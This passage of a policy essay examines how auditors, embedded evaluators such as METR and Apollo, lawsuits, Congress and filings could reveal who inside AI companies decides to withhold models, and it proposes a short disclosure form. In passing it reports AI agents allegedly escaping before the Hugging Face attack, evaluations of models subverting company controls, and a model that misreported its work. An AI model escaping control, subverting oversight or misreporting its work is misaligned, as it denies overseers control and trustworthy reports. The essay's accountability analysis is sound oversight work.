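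An auditor with that access could compare the SAG's recommendations with what OpenAI did. But the auditor's job is to check compliance with a framework the company writes. OpenAI's current rules allow the chief executive to reject the group's advice, so an auditor could find full compliance and leave the disagreement out of the report. Illinois officials might not learn of the disagreement either. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to unredacted audit reports, though developers must keep them while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward.

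Another Illinois provision may do more to reveal employees' warnings. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the employees who use it, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. OpenAI's directors mostly have to ask for documents, and the summary would give them a reason to ask. It would also leave a dated record of the warning. However, a warning raised three weeks before a launch might not appear in a summary until after the launch.

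### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working inside a company can observe a decision as it is being made. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) presents the technical case for this access. Outsiders used to test the final version of a model shortly before release, too late to catch problems that arise during training or internal use. Apollo, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models.

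Anthropic has gone further in carrying out the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it has begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, who get offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

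This arrangement could produce good evidence within weeks. In January Anthropic will judge whether it has made enough progress to end its pretraining delay. METR's staff may be able to see who writes the assessment, when executives first discuss it, and whose judgment is decisive. They would have to treat these questions as part of studying the company's practices, though their main subject is the risk from its models.

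METR has no access to legally privileged information. American courts protect confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, so if people argue over withholding a model in emails to the company's lawyers, METR may be unable to see the most revealing documents. Copying a lawyer on a message doesn't make it privileged, but METR would have trouble challenging a claim that it is without seeing the message.

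OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, none of which is tasked with finding out who makes decisions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of the quality of the company's alignment tests. METR will study behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside models as they train.

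The rules on talking to staff are the main obstacle. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, explains that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such programs have no standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

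If an unapproved tester at OpenAI wanted to tell Apollo that he had recommended shelving a model and nobody had answered, OpenAI would learn of the approach first. Even if they spoke, Apollo couldn't publish what he said unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could, however, disclose that OpenAI had declined to attest, which would itself be a small piece of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He is glad the program exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

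Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that an investigation is not independent when the company has so much say over who investigates and whom they may question. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own terms support much of this criticism. The article also notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than their own. To work out who first proposed a pause, investigators would need to read a few dozen messages carefully, which they could do themselves if they knew where to look.

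OpenAI links its program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six technology companies signed the accord in September 2026, and Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord also provides for a board committee, which could ask for every recommendation and override and would be entitled to answers. OpenAI has had such a committee since 2024, but outsiders still don't know how often the company's leadership rejects advice. The accord is voluntary, so the government couldn't penalize a company whose committee never asked.

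### Courts, Congress and investors

Lawsuits can bring out private messages and compel people to testify, as *Musk v. OpenAI* did. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, the first such suit by a state according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI missed the signs, there was no warning to escalate, but if it ignored them, somebody received a warning and did nothing, and the state's lawyers might find out who that was.

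The case could also explain the 15 days between OpenAI's first security incident on 5 July and the wider shutdown on 20 July. The state could ask who allowed the cyber evaluations to resume and who stopped them, but it may not need to. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can argue that the company is responsible without showing which officers made each decision. A settlement might also leave the files closed.

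The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Such messages would rarely show how people argued inside the company. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address such incidents and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has tested the allegations.

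Congress can subpoena witnesses and documents without waiting for an injury, so it could investigate a model that never reached the public. But members of Congress often start with letters, such as the one Warren and Trahan sent to Altman, and a company can answer a letter in general terms. Hearings give each member only a few minutes, which is barely enough to establish a sequence of dates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, could spend longer on the documents. But it generally keeps what it collects confidential while it investigates, and it usually looks at whether a company deceived or harmed its customers. It might take an interest if a company gave a false public account of why it withheld a model, but probably not if the account was only vague.

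Stock market filings are good evidence that a delay happened, as with Anthropic's pretraining. As a listed company, Anthropic must now report regularly on matters important to investors, and a long delay to a major model would probably count. It need not identify who proposed the delay, since investors care mainly about its cost. OpenAI is not yet listed, so it doesn't have these reporting duties. Shareholders of companies incorporated in Delaware can sometimes inspect board minutes if they show a proper purpose. The minutes might show whether directors discussed a model, but not what happened in the committee below them.

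### A disclosure that reveals no secrets

Most of these channels depend on a release, an incident or a suspected violation, so a company that quietly withholds a model seldom triggers them. The simplest remedy would be for companies to publish a short form whenever they announce withholding a model. The table shows what the invented company would write if the lead tester's objection had stopped the launch.

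| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the company decided | To withhold the model from general release; staff use continues |
| Office that made the final decision | Chief executive |
| First written recommendation to withhold | From the testing team, before executives took up the question |
| Committee's recommendation | Release with extra monitoring |
| Did the decision follow it? | No |
| Written dissents | One |
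| Who can lift the restriction | Chief executive, after another committee review |

If a committee made the decision, the form would show that the first recommendation came from the committee and that the decision followed. If the chief executive had made up her mind beforehand, the form would show that no recommendation existed when she took up the question. The form also records whether staff may still use the model, which announcements often leave unclear. It contains no test results, methods or personal names.

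Companies should also publish how many recommendations their committees made to release or withhold a model, and how many of each kind their leaders rejected. The totals should include models the public has never heard of, because otherwise a company could report only the decisions that make it look good. If one year's totals would identify a particular model, the company could combine two or three years.

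Outsiders would need some assurance that the entries were true. METR's team at Anthropic could compare the form with the documents, as could an Illinois auditor from 2028 if the company included the form in its framework. To guard against backdating, a company could give an evaluator a cryptographic hash of each recommendation on the day of filing. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals practically nothing about the contents, but changing a single word changes the code. If a dispute arose later, the evaluator could confirm that the recommendation existed on that date and that nobody had rewritten it.

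The form would not solve the problem of anticipated reactions, or reveal that the chief executive had privately persuaded the committee's chair. But she would have to persuade the chair before anyone filed a recommendation, and at a company where testers write theirs early, she would often be too late.

### The objection from legal risk

Company lawyers would probably object that recorded dissent creates evidence against the company, since anyone harmed by a model could cite a memo that had called it too dangerous to release. If employees know that a company counts and publishes dissents, they may telephone instead of writing, or soften "withhold" to "consider further monitoring". A committee might avoid formal recommendations that its leaders would have to reject in public. Unwritten warnings are easier to forget, so the company could make worse decisions even if its records looked tidier.

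This is a serious objection, and research on silence at work gives it some support. It is weakest for models a company withholds, because nobody outside has used them, so few people could claim harm from them, and the dissent shows that the company listened. The legal risk rises if the company later releases something similar. A memo that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misreported its work could be awkward for OpenAI if a customer sued over the same fault in GPT-6.2 Astra.

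However, the awkward memo would exist with or without the form. OpenAI already promises to document the SAG's reasoning, and a court could order the company to hand over that documentation. The form would add only that someone dissented and whether the decision went the other way. A company that overruled a dissenter for good reasons could also benefit from a record of them, because without one a jury may assume that nobody considered the danger.

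Lawmakers could reduce the remaining risk by barring plaintiffs from using the form itself as evidence, while leaving the underlying documents as available as they are now. American law similarly keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the causes of air accidents out of lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can write frankly.

Employees' candor is harder to protect. Recording everything they say would be a mistake, because people need to be able to think aloud in a meeting and change their minds. The form therefore includes the positions people took and when, but not the discussion. At Morton Thiokol before the Challenger launch, the form would have shown that managers reversed the engineers' recommendation, but not what the managers said to one another first.
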